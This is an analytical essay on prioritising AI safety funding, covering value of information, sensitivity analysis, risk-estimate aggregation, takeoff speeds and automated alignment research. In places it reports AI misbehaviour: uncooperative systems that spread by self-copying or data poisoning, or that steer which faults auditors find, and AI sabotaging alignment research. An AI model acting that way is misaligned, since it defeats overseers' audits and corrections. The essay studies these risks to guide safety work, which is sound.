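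The A/B example shows why the third step matters so much. There, knowing whether alignment was easy or hard was worth only 0.030, compared with 0.256 for a guaranteed solution, because programmes A and B were the only options. Suppose there were also a long pause that gave a 60 percent chance of a good outcome in either scenario. Without more information, the best choice would still be B, at 0.634. Someone who knew the scenario would choose A if alignment were easy and the pause if it were hard:

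0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.78

Information about how hard alignment is becomes much more valuable when it could lead to a drastic action that makes sense only if alignment is hard. In that case, the value of knowing the scenario rises from 0.030 to 0.146, which is more than half the value of a solution, and the value of a study that is right four times out of five rises from 0.013 to 0.076.

But a research funder can't order a pause. If proof that alignment was hard led governments to agree to a pause only a third of the time, perfect information would be worth about 0.07. If governments would never agree, its value would fall back to 0.030. Evidence that convinces specialists might also be quite different from evidence that convinces a government.

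The second step of the argument is also open to doubt. Some failures may appear only when AI approaches human ability, because until then people can correct most of the mistakes they see. In that case, small models could make alignment look easier than it is. Researchers might also solve a series of easy problems and conclude that they will solve the hard ones too.

A broader objection is that more forecasting would add little value. Even a perfect forecast wouldn't align any AI system. Forecasters mostly sift existing arguments, so they may learn much more in their first few weeks on a question than in the next few. Researchers looking for solutions can keep finding new things to try, and their work tends to improve forecasts more than the reverse. Prizes for better forecasts could therefore draw talented people away from more useful work. The choice between two alignment methods may also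 depend much more on whether each is technically plausible than on when AGI arrives.

This objection applies more to individual researchers than to large funders. A researcher who spends a month improving a forecast may go back to the same project, but a foundation that concluded the risk was far higher than it had thought might move most of its budget to AI safety. The objection is also weaker against experiments on how difficult alignment is than against debates about when advanced AI will arrive, because trying to produce deception in a small model gives alignment researchers something to work on whatever the result.

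### Tracking how misbehaviour spreads

EleutherAI proposes two kinds of measurement that could reduce the uncertainty in its model of cooperative and uncooperative AI labour. The first is a retrospective audit, which tests an old AI system with newer methods. Suppose developers found misbehaviour in 2 percent of a system's tasks when they released it, and a better audit three years later finds it in 4 percent. The original audit then caught at most half of the misbehaviour. EleutherAI currently assumes that monitors catch half, and a series of such audits could replace that assumption with evidence.

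For this comparison, developers would need to preserve their old models, their old auditing methods and a representative sample of the settings in which people used the models. They could then audit the old models with new methods to see how much the old audits missed, and audit new models with the old methods to see whether familiar kinds of misbehaviour are becoming rarer.

The second measurement is a reproduction number. For a disease, this is the average number of new infections that each infection causes, and an outbreak grows when the number is above 1. For AI, it would measure how much further misbehaviour each instance causes. EleutherAI wants separate estimates for each route by which misbehaviour could spread, including AI systems that copy themselves, poisoned training data, and traits that pass from one generation of models to the next.

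Measuring reproduction numbers could well change a budget. EleutherAI's case for roughly tripling investment in safety depends on treating all misbehaviour as self-propagating. A funder who learned that only a tenth of misbehaviour was self-propagating might spend the extra money on something else. EleutherAI doesn't calculate the value of the measurement, which would require the cost of the extra safety work and the probability of each result.

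Audits can also make models seem safer than they are. EleutherAI would trust audits more if new methods kept finding problems in new models but found few more in old ones, which would suggest that auditors had found most of the old models' problems. Newer audits still find more misbehaviour in old models. Even if they stopped finding more, that could be because auditing had stopped improving. A sufficiently capable uncooperative system might also control which faults auditors find.

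### Answers that arrive too late

A retrospective audit reveals what monitors missed, but EleutherAI warns that estimates of how much they missed may settle too late to guide important decisions. An audit that took two years would not help in the model's fastest failures, which unfold within about five months of AI labour matching human labour.

Conditional trees have a similar problem, because the questions that remove the most uncertainty are answered late. For the experts, questions about events by 2030 removed an average of 0.6 percent of the uncertainty about extinction, while questions about 2050 to 2070 removed 5.9 percent. Their highest-scoring question asks whether an aligned and highly capable AI system exists by 2070. Anyone who expects such systems much sooner will have to make the main decisions long before the answer comes.

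A late answer is worth less even if it can still change some spending. Suppose the funder in the A/B example has already spent half the budget on B when the scenario becomes known. The answer can then improve only the remaining half, so if benefits are proportional to spending, its value falls from 0.030 to 0.015. If the funder has already committed the whole budget, or the donor has restricted it to one programme, the answer is worth nothing to that funder.

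People can prepare to act before the evidence arrives. EleutherAI recommends that companies and governments build the capacity to respond quickly and forcefully to warning signs, since in its model some warning often comes before a bad outcome. A funder could likewise hold back part of a budget until a study is finished, and decide beforehand which results would lead it to fund A and which B.

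## How far do the results depend on the assumed parameters?

Sensitivity analysis measures how far each input can change before another choice becomes better. A funder needs to know this to decide in advance which results would change a plan. It matters a great deal here because almost every number in the models above is somebody's judgement.

### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method is to change one input, hold the others fixed and recalculate. In the A/B example, with made-up ranges for four of the inputs, this gives:

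| Input (original value) | Range | Expected outcome with B | B's lead over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that alignment is easy (0.6) | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.526 to 0.742 | 0.064 to −0.012 |
| Chance of a good outcome if alignment is easy but unsolved (0.70) | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.586 to 0.682 | 0.002 to 0.050 |
| B's chance of success if alignment is hard (0.3) | 0.15 to 0.45 | 0.592 to 0.676 | −0.016 to 0.068 |
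| Chance of a good outcome if alignment is hard and unsolved (0.10) | 0 to 0.2 | 0.606 to 0.662 | 0.034 to 0.018 |

A negative lead means that A is the better choice. If p is the probability that alignment is easy, the two programmes tie when

0.17 + 0.73p = 0.31 + 0.54p

so A overtakes B once p passes 0.737. A also wins if B's chance of solving hard alignment is below about 0.21. The other two inputs move the expected outcome by 6 to 10 percentage points, but the funder should pick B throughout their ranges.

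B is still better than A if the stakes are multiplied by ten, because every value grows by the same factor. If a good future is worth ten times as much as the funder thought, A's value rises from 0.608 to 6.08, B's from 0.634 to 6.34, and the value of knowing the scenario from 0.03 to 0.3. The stakes matter when the funder compares these programmes with something whose value hasn't changed, such as the money a study would cost or a grant to fight poverty.

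Changing one input at a time can miss combinations that reverse the ranking. B stays ahead of A if the probability of the easy scenario rises to 0.7 or if B's chance of success in the hard scenario falls to 0.25, as long as only one of these changes happens. A ranks higher if both do.

### Splitting up the variance

Variance-based methods let all the inputs vary at once and then work out how much of the variation in the result comes from each. The most common measure is the Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol:

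First-order index = Var(E[result given the input]) / Var(result)

To calculate an input's first-order index, the analyst fixes that input at one value, averages the result over all the other inputs, repeats this for other values, and measures how much the averages vary. The total index also includes the variation that the input causes in combination with others.

When probabilities are multiplied in a chain, the effect of each step depends on the others. In the earlier two-step chain, half of the experts gave each step a probability of 0.1 and half gave it 0.9. Each step alone accounts for 38 percent of the variance in the product. The remaining 24 percent comes from their interaction, because a higher probability for one step raises the product much more when the other is also high. Each step's total index includes this interaction, so it is 62 percent.

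A high Sobol index doesn't make an input worth investigating. Suppose the funder in the A/B example is unsure about two inputs, and the two ends of each range in the table above are equally likely:

| Input | Share of the variance in B's expected outcome | EVPPI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good outcome if alignment is easy but unsolved | 57% | 0 |
| B's chance of success if alignment is hard | 43% | 0.008 |

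The first input causes more of the variation, but the funder would pick B whatever value that input takes. The second input can make A the better choice, so only the second has a positive expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI). EVPPI is the most useful of the three methods for a funder, but it requires a list of options to choose from. The tests of AI risk models described below had no such list, so they show how much an estimate of risk can change but not whether anyone should act differently.

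### A chain of uncertain probabilities

Froolow, the pseudonymous health economist who pointed out that disagreement lowers the median risk, surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. Of these, 14 considered themselves at least marginally expert. Respondents estimated the probability of each of six steps adapted from Carlsmith's argument, assuming that someone invents AGI. Froolow then simulated 5,000 futures, each time picking a random respondent's answer for each step and multiplying the six answers together. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had developed this method to study why we see no alien civilisations.

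The risk of catastrophically losing control of AI was below 3 percent in about half of the simulated futures, and 50 percent or more in about 5 percent of them.

The shape is lopsided because the steps' probabilities are multiplied, so one high answer can't make up for one very low answer. Six steps at 60 percent each give a risk of about 5 percent. If one step falls to 10 percent, the risk drops below 1 percent, and raising another step to 100 percent brings it back only to 1.3 percent.

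Froolow's headline estimate was 1.6 percent, far below what most of the respondents believed. But the same survey gives very different estimates depending on how the analyst combines the answers:

| Method | Risk |
|---|---|
| Average the answers to each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Mix answers from different people, then take the ordinary mean | 9.7% |
| Mix answers from different people, then take the geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% |
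| Multiply each person's own six answers, then take the ordinary mean | 17.3% |
| Multiply each person's own six answers, then take the geometric mean of the odds | 2.3% |
| Ask each person for the overall risk, then average | 23.2% |

The geometric mean of the odds converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds, takes the appropriate root and converts the result back to a probability. It gives answers close to zero much more influence than the ordinary mean does. Froolow also used it for the averages in the first and last rows.

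As with Carlsmith's estimates, drawing the answers independently does not change the mean risk, which is 9.7 percent here. The drop to 1.6 percent comes from using a different kind of average.

The geometric mean of the odds can mislead a funder. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an event has a 1 percent or a 49 percent chance. Its overall chance is 25 percent, so a bet that wins $80 if it happens and loses $20 if it doesn't is worth taking. The geometric mean gives about 9 percent, which would make the same bet look bad.

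The geometric mean is easier to justify when the numbers are different forecasts of the same event, and in some large tests it has predicted better than the ordinary mean. But this supports using it on people's total estimates, whereas Froolow mixed different people's answers to different steps. Keeping each person's answers together, so that pessimism about one step can go with pessimism about another, raises the ordinary mean from 9.7 to 17.3 percent.

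The survey answers are also hard to reconcile with one another. The respondents' direct estimates of the risk average 23.2 percent, but the products of their own six answers, averaged in the same way, come to 2.3 percent. Missing answers may explain some of the gap, and some respondents may have been thinking of routes to catastrophe that the six steps leave out.

A few extreme answers have a large effect on the headline figure. When Froolow dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the figure rose from 1.6 to about 7 percent. The distribution's lopsided shape is more robust. In versions based on the self-described experts and on Carlsmith's reviewers, 35 to 40 percent of the simulated futures still had a risk below 3 percent.

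### Is there a low-risk world to discover?

Froolow recommends that funders prepare separate plans for a low-risk and a high-risk world, and spend much more on finding out which one we live in. The most informative step was whether a misaligned AI could gain enough power to disempower humanity. The experts also differed most from everyone else on this step, with an average answer of 76 percent, against 57 percent for all respondents.

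Finding out which world we live in can be very useful. A homeowner who hears that houses in the area have a 10 percent chance of catching fire each year might buy expensive insurance. If it turns out that houses wired by one careless electrician have a 50 percent chance and all the others have a 1 percent chance, the owner should find out who did the wiring. If it was that electrician, the owner should replace the wiring, and if not, the owner can stop worrying.

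AI risk may not divide neatly into futures where alignment is easy and futures where it is hard. Suppose two people both put the risk at 50 percent. One thinks it depends on unforeseeable chance events, while the other thinks alignment will turn out to be either trivial or nearly impossible. Research into how hard alignment is would be valuable if the second person is right and nearly useless if the first is. Respondents to Froolow's survey gave single probabilities, so we can't tell from their answers which of these views they held.

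An error in the estimate of overall risk can also have the same effect as a change in the stakes. Raising the estimate from 1.6 to 17.3 percent makes removing the risk about eleven times as valuable, but it doesn't change the ranking of two programmes that would each remove a fixed share of the risk. The ranking could change if the new estimate came from a different view of one step, because the two programmes may act on different steps.

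### Changing the model instead of the numbers

The tests so far address doubt about a model's numbers, but there is also structural uncertainty, which is doubt about the model's form, including which causes it contains and how they connect. For example, Froolow's six-step chain has no dates, so it can't represent researchers solving alignment in time to prevent a catastrophe.

A second model uses the same survey and almost the same steps, but assumes that whichever of three events comes first prevents the other two: a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, an unrelated disaster, or a complete solution to alignment. For each simulated future, it takes the dates of these events from the survey. This assumption lowers the estimated risk from out-of-control AI by about a third, from 9.8 to 6.7 percent.

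The drop comes from the order of events. It can't come from the effect that produced the 1.6 percent, because the model keeps the probability of each step at its average. The respondents' median date for an AI catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and their median date for a solution was 2060, so a model that used only the medians would always have the solution arrive too late. But about a fifth of the respondents expected the solution to come first.

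Varying the six original probabilities could not have revealed this effect, because the date of a solution wasn't among them. The race model also lets a funder value speed, since finishing alignment research five years sooner can prevent a catastrophe, whereas it makes no difference in the chain without dates. Delaying AI can also prevent a catastrophe, and moving the invention of AGI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halves the risk.

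The 6.7 percent figure also has problems. The model assumes that researchers solve alignment in a single step and that progress depends on time, not on money or expertise. It picks dates at random from the survey, so it may pair one person's early date for a solution with another person's late date for a catastrophe. AI risk falls by 3 points, but the chance of a good future rises by less, because some futures avoid an AI catastrophe only because a nuclear war or a permanent dictatorship comes first.

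*AI Survival Stories* (2026) uses another structure, classifying the ways humanity might survive advanced AI to roughly estimate the probability that AI destroys humanity. Small changes in the assumptions have a large effect in this kind of model too. If there are five ways to avoid disaster and each has a 90 percent chance of failing after the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 59 percent, but it falls to 33 percent if each has an 80 percent chance of failing. The paper also argues that different survival stories call for different responses to AI, so the choice of structure could affect what a funder supports as well as the estimated risk.

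### Does the danger have to end?

The value of preventing extinction depends on how long humanity would last afterward. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that, contrary to intuition, making the world safer is often no more valuable when the world is more dangerous, because a high risk that persists leaves less of a future to save.

His simplest model, which he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, gives every century the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

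v(1 − r)/r

Lowering the assumed risk from 20 percent to 0.1 percent per century raises the value of the future from four centuries like this one to nearly a thousand.

Halving the risk in this century alone is worth half of v in this model, whether the risk starts at 20 percent or 2 percent. When the risk is higher, halving it is more likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly. Removing one percentage point of risk, however, is worth less when the risk is high.

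Thorstad then makes the future more valuable, and finds that pessimism about risk lowers the value of safety work even more. Suppose each century's value grows with the square of its position, counting this century as the first, so the hundredth is 10,000 times as valuable as this one. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 4.5 times the value of this century if the risk is 20 percent in every century, but 49,950 times if it is 0.2 percent. Making the reduction last doesn't add much value. In the simple model, lowering a 20 percent risk by a tenth in every century is worth only five ninths of this century's value.

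The result changes if the danger is temporary. Many people who expect high risk now also expect it to fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries, a view known as the time of perils hypothesis. Thorstad's equations give the following values, in centuries like this one, for removing a tenth of this century's 20 percent risk:

| How long the risk stays at 20% per century | If it then falls to 1% | If it then falls to 0.01% |
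|---|---|---|
| This century only | 2 | 200 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 82 |
| 20 centuries | 0.13 | 3 |
| For ever | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The same work can be worth 2,000 times as much in one cell as in another, even with the same risk today. Its value depends on both how long the dangerous period lasts and how high the risk is afterwards. Thorstad argues that the evidence for the time of perils hypothesis is weak, and that without this hypothesis, reducing extinction risk may still be valuable but not astronomically so. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends these models to risks that vary over time and to safety work whose effects fade at different rates.

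Critics reply that a small chance of lasting safety is enough. Someone who gives the top right cell a 10 percent probability, and otherwise expects the risk to last forever, would value the work at about 20 centuries. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply to a related paper by Thorstad, makes this argument with much larger numbers. It supposes a 10 percent chance that near-zero risk is achievable and a 10 percent chance that humanity gets that far. Together these lower the value of preventing extinction by a factor of 100, which hardly matters if the future could contain 10^52 people. Advanced AI might itself make humanity that safe.

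The reply is correct about the arithmetic, but it changes the case for safety work. One reader objected that the case now requires a technology that is dangerous today and could later remove nearly all other dangers, which is harder to accept for people who doubt that superintelligence is possible. Another pointed out that in ordinary life, the expected payoff often shrinks as the promised reward grows. If the whole value of safety work comes from a small chance of an enormous future, it depends on probabilities that nobody can estimate well.

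The long-run risk may also be lower than economists often assume. The economist Nicholas Stern used an annual extinction risk of 0.1 percent, but *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites Yew-Kwang Ng's view that this is at least ten times too high. In the simple model, the future is worth about 10 centuries at Stern's rate and about 100 at a rate ten times lower. If both rates are equally plausible, its expected value is about 55 centuries, most of which comes from the longer future. The same critique notes that many disasters, including most nuclear wars, would probably leave survivors, whereas Thorstad's model assumes they would end humanity's future.

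For a funder choosing between two AI safety programmes, much of this debate raises or lowers the value of both by the same factor. The exception is when one programme would help end the dangerous period and the other would only help people survive the next few decades. The debate matters much more to a foundation choosing between AI safety and poverty relief, unless the foundation relies on an argument like Jones's, which counts only the lives of people alive today.

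### How much today's estimates differ

Estimates of the risk from AI vary widely, even among people who work on it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports researchers' estimates of 10 percent, 20 percent and sometimes far more. These numbers often refer to different events. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people who give a probability of "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation.

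| Who | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| David Dalrymple, before January 2026 | AI causes human extinction | 40–50% |
| David Dalrymple, since January 2026 | The same, even with no further progress on alignment | 5–8% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment of humanity before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |

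Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, changed his estimate the most. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that he now thinks current models are more aligned than he had expected, and that he is optimistic about using AI to oversee AI. His new estimate assumes no further progress on alignment, so it is close to a simulation's "unsolved" setting. If solving alignment removed all the risk, the value of solving it would have fallen, on his numbers, from about 45 percentage points to about 6.5, or by about a factor of seven.

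Other researchers see much of the same progress and draw different conclusions. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thinks current methods will be enough. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says the field is still working "on easy mode" because models aren't yet superhuman. In the A/B example, a funder who agrees with Garriga-Alonso might raise the probability of the easy scenario from 0.6 to 0.8 and switch to programme A, while one who agrees with Leike would keep funding B.

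Knowing how much effort would reduce the risk is more useful to a funder than knowing the overall level of risk. Two people could agree that the risk is 25 percent and still disagree about how much another $100 million would reduce it. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring the risk from misalignment down to 7 percent. Transformer quotes him as saying that the risk is "very elastic to how much people try".

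Forecast dates also vary. The 59 leaders' median year for an even chance of AGI was 2033. The two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate gave dates about 400 years apart, though for a far more demanding event than the arrival of AGI. Individual forecasters also revise their dates. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the best-known forecasters of rapid AI progress, had revised his.

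A change in the assumed date of AGI, unlike a change in the stakes, can easily reverse a ranking of research programmes. A programme that starts in 2026 and needs ten years would finish too late to help with an AGI built in 2033, but in good time for one built in 2045. A less ambitious programme that takes three years would be ready for both.

### Why the winner usually disappoints

Even if every estimate is unbiased, the highest one is probably too high. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten research programmes would each lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, but the estimates of their effects have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest estimate will average about 2.5 points, or about 3.5 if there are 100 programmes. In both cases, a funder who picks the programme with the highest estimate will lower the risk by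 only 1 point.

The remedy is to shrink each estimate towards a prior, meaning what the funder would have expected from a typical programme before seeing the estimate:

Adjusted estimate = prior + w × (estimate − prior)

w = variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + variance of the error)

The weight w is close to 1 when the estimate is precise and close to 0 when it is mostly noise. Suppose programmes lower the risk by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point:

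| | Estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Weight | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme F | 3 points | 2 points | 0.2 | 1.4 points |
| Programme G | 2 points | 0.5 points | 0.8 | 1.8 points |

F looks better at first, but G is better after shrinkage because G's estimate is more reliable. If both estimates had equally large errors, shrinkage would leave the order unchanged and only lower the expected benefit of the top option. That would still matter when comparing the benefit with the cost.

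The curse is especially dangerous for long rankings with few raters. A funder using the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, for example, should shrink an average of three ratings more than an average of ten. Estimates of the value of information can have the same bias. If an analyst uses too few simulation runs to find the best option for each possible answer, the option that looks best will sometimes just have had the luckiest runs, and the answer will seem more valuable than it is.

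Shrinking the estimates can't correct an error they all share, such as a starting risk that is far too high. It also requires a prior, which is hard to derive for AI safety because there is little record of what past programmes achieved. Suppose an analyst estimates that a programme is 100 times as effective as a typical one, with the same 500-fold uncertainty range as Denkenberger and colleagues' estimate for AI safety. Shrinking reduces the estimate to 3.5 times if programmes typically differ from one another by a factor of about 3, and to 16 times if they differ by a factor of about 10.

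## How should effort be divided between scenarios?

A funder with a fair estimate for every programme still has to decide which futures to aim at. It seems natural to plan for the most likely one, but extra effort may achieve little there. A better guide is a scenario's weight, its probability multiplied by the good that extra effort does in it:

Weight = probability of the scenario × rise in the chance of a solution × gain from a solution

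In the A/B example, a solution raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.25 if alignment is easy and by 0.70 if it is hard. Raising the probability of a solution by one percentage point is therefore worth 0.6 × 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0015 in the easy scenario and 0.4 × 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.0028 in the hard one. The hard scenario deserves nearly twice the weight even though it is less likely, and it should get more weight than the easy one as long as its probability is above about 0.26.

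That comparison assumes that a percentage point of solution probability costs the same in both scenarios, which is doubtful, since hard problems usually take more work. The easy scenario has the higher weight if the money that buys one point there buys less than about 0.54 points in the hard scenario. The example's programmes fall below that threshold, since a whole budget buys up to 80 points in the easy scenario (with A) but at most 30 in the hard one (with B).

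B is still the better programme, because each programme helps in both scenarios. After weighting by probability, A adds 0.120 through easy futures and 0.028 through hard ones, for a total of 0.148. B adds 0.090 and 0.084, for a total of 0.174. A funder who picked the scenario with the most to gain and then the best programme for it would wrongly choose A.

### Fast and slow takeoffs

In a 2014 essay, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord applied similar reasoning to AI takeoff, the period between AI of roughly human ability and AI that far exceeds people at almost everything. A fast takeoff might last days or months, and a slow one years or decades. They expect much more safety work in a slow takeoff. Researchers would know by then what kind of system they were dealing with, which could make their work several times as valuable. The public would also see the danger coming, and might support hundreds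 of times as much work as researchers had done before. Work done today would be a tiny part of the total in a slow takeoff but a large part in a fast one, so they recommend aiming it at fast takeoffs.

*Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* argues that in a fast takeoff, people motivated by existential risk would probably do most of the alignment research. In a slow one, many of the same problems would appear earlier in ordinary AI products, and companies would have their own reasons to fix them.

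Some made-up numbers show how strong this argument can be. Suppose researchers do 1,000 person-years of work in total if takeoff is fast and 100,000 if it is slow. Nobody knows how much work alignment needs, so suppose it needs between 100 and 1 million person-years, with each tenfold range equally likely. Researchers then succeed in a quarter of fast takeoffs and three quarters of slow ones. But one more person-year is 100 times as likely to make the difference in a fast takeoff, so fast takeoffs deserve more weight unless their probability is below about 1 percent.

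Fast takeoffs deserve less weight if they may be beyond help. Someone who was sure that alignment needs at least 10,000 person-years should give them no weight. When a reader of the essay raised this possibility, the reply was that it calls for only a modest adjustment, because no existing argument about the difficulty of alignment is strong enough to justify such confidence. The numbers above partly support that reply, since even a 90 percent chance that fast takeoffs are hopeless would only cut their advantage from 100 times to 10.

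These weights also assume that the funder can't affect which scenario arrives. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore give different advice to people who can influence the speed of takeoff. A technical researcher can reasonably plan for a fast takeoff, but a strategist who did the same would overlook the benefit of making one less likely. Their example is AI modelled on the brain, which might be especially hard to understand and control. That would be bad in a fast takeoff, but an AI that is hard to understand may also be slower to improve itself, so this design might make a fast takeoff less likely.

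### What one more researcher adds

The takeoff argument depends on marginal value, the effect of a little more work, which can be much smaller than the average effect of the same amount of work. One published estimate of the value of a career in AI safety used the average instead. It assumed that the field had a 10 percent chance of averting disaster in cases where AI would otherwise be misaligned, then divided that by the number of people in the field. A reader objected that 500 people would probably have much more than half the chance that 1,000 people have.

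For example, if 1,000 people together have a 10 percent chance of success, they add an average of 0.01 percentage points each. But if 500 of them alone would have had an 8 percent chance, the other 500 add only 0.004 points each. If every doubling of the field adds two points, the next person adds about 0.003, less than a third of the average. The reader recommended thinking in doublings, as Denkenberger and colleagues did in their comparison with resilient foods, and the estimate was revised to correct for diminishing returns.

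Using averages also distorts comparisons between scenarios. In the takeoff example, dividing the chance of success by the amount of work makes a person-year look 33 times as valuable in a fast takeoff as in a slow one, but an additional person-year is actually 100 times as valuable.

Diminishing returns aren't guaranteed, however. Another reader doubted that anyone could work out the true returns curve, since a large organisation might succeed where any number of people working separately would fail. If a safety method needs several parts before it works at all, the people who supply the last part add more than average.

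### Preparing for an early or a late date

Funders face a similar choice between planning for advanced AI to arrive soon or later. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Forethought accepts two reasons to concentrate on 2027, that less safety work will exist by then and that the risk of an AI takeover will be higher, but notes that a later date leaves time for money, staff and knowledge to grow. The effective altruism community, which supports much of this work, has historically grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources two to six times.

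Preventing a takeover is also worth more if the future it saves is better. The note gives two estimates, one from each author, of the chance that a future without an AI takeover would be close to the best possible. Each estimate multiplies the probabilities of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, empowering people with good enough values, and not going wrong later through bad reasoning or failed bargains between groups.

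| Full automation by the end of | One author's estimate | The other's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

(The four probabilities behind the 0.14 actually multiply to 0.16.)

The two authors disagree widely about how good the future will be, but a funder choosing between dates needs to know only the relative value of work aimed at each. Before weighting by probability, work aimed at 2027 is better than work aimed at 2035 only if it reduces takeover risk by at least 29 percent more on one author's estimates, or 54 percent more on the other's. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet that threshold. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well so quickly. Work on improving a future without a takeover, such as preventing coups, probably does the most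 good if automation comes later, because a takeover is then less likely to make that work irrelevant.

The ratios are too uncertain to justify an exact split of effort. The authors say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made 2027 the most valuable date. Their calculation is still a good reason not to assume that the most urgent scenario deserves all the effort.

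### What to leave to AI systems

The choice between working now and working later changes if AI systems will do much of the later work. Suppose that, without help from AI, a grant today would raise the chance of solving problem A by 10 percentage points or problem B by 4 (the numbers are made up). If AI will solve A anyway in 80 percent of futures and B in only 10 percent, the grant makes a difference to A in 20 percent of futures and to B in 90 percent. Its expected benefit falls to 2 points for A and 3.6 points for B, so B now ranks above A.

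A funder therefore needs to judge which problems people can safely and usefully hand over. Several features make a problem a better candidate:

- People can tell good work on it from work that only looks good.
- Many AI agents can work on it at once without waiting for one another.
- It splits into tasks that would take a person hours instead of months.
- Progress leads fairly directly to aligning superintelligent AI.
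- AI companies understand why it matters, since they will probably direct most of the AI labour.

Experiments on controlling untrusted models do well on many of these points. Theories of intelligence and agency tend to do badly, because one unsolved question can block all other progress. Interpretability shows why the first point matters. A method that explains half of what a model does can look impressive, even if the dangerous part is in the last 1 percent. Thousands of AI agents could produce many such results without making anyone safer.

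Carlsmith, the philosopher whose six-step argument several of the earlier models use, thinks people should concentrate on building AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. This can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would meet that standard. It is probably much easier, and it would speed up the rest of the work. If he is right, people only have to solve enough of the alignment problem themselves to trust their AI researchers.

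The main obstacle Carlsmith discusses is checking the work. Researchers can test empirical claims with experiments and check mathematical claims with proofs, and science has a good record at both. But some alignment research is conceptual, such as deciding which dangers to plan for or whether an overall safety argument holds. People can judge it only by thinking and arguing, and they often still disagree. Carlsmith would automate the empirical work first, then use large amounts of it to test methods for overseeing the conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that building the first trustworthy AI researchers won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. He also warns that the plan could fail if the AI sabotages the research, or if developers give the research too little time, money or computing power.

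His comparison with ordinary science has a weakness. Scientists usually correct their mistakes by trying again, but wrongly judging a powerful AI to be safe might be impossible to undo. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* identifies two judgements where this is a particular danger. One is using tests in safe conditions to judge how an AI would behave where it could do serious harm. The other is combining many pieces of evidence that may share the same flaw, so that the overall conclusion is overconfident even though each result is sound. People would make these judgements early in automation, and AI agents would gradually take them over. Human work on making them well is therefore unlikely to become redundant soon.

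Some non-technical work is also hard to delegate. *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* gives the example of reducing races between AI companies. It also discusses the common argument that research on preventing extreme suffering in the future is a low priority because aligned AI could do it later. A funder who accepts this argument should also discount any alignment research that AI could do.

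### How much can automated researchers do?

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI agents on ten alignment problems that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistakes) and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of past research, proposed a training method, wrote it up, and submitted its code to a monitor for approval. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, sent it to a separate program for scoring, shared the result with the other agents and started again.

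Each method was scored on what share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed, combined across three to five benchmarks. A method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero. The rules also excluded methods that used test data, copied a stronger model's behaviour, or significantly harmed the trained model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

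Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the problem. For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven problems that people attempted, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. At about $4 an hour for each agent, a team of five costs roughly $130 for 6.4 hours, not counting the chips used for training. Eight hours of one researcher's time costs $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

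Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was selected from about 150 noisy attempts, so its score is biased upward by the optimizer's curse. Comparing the agents with the average human proposal can also mislead. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human proposals averaged 20 percent, but Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at only 20 percent.

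Human ideas didn't help the agents, which may be the most useful result for a funder. Thirty runs that each started from a researcher's proposal did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Paying people to think up fixes for failures that already have good benchmarks therefore looks like a poor use of money. Building more benchmarks looks like a better use, because agents that worked on a single benchmark found methods that didn't carry over to other tests. Someone also has to discover the failures that no benchmark covers yet.

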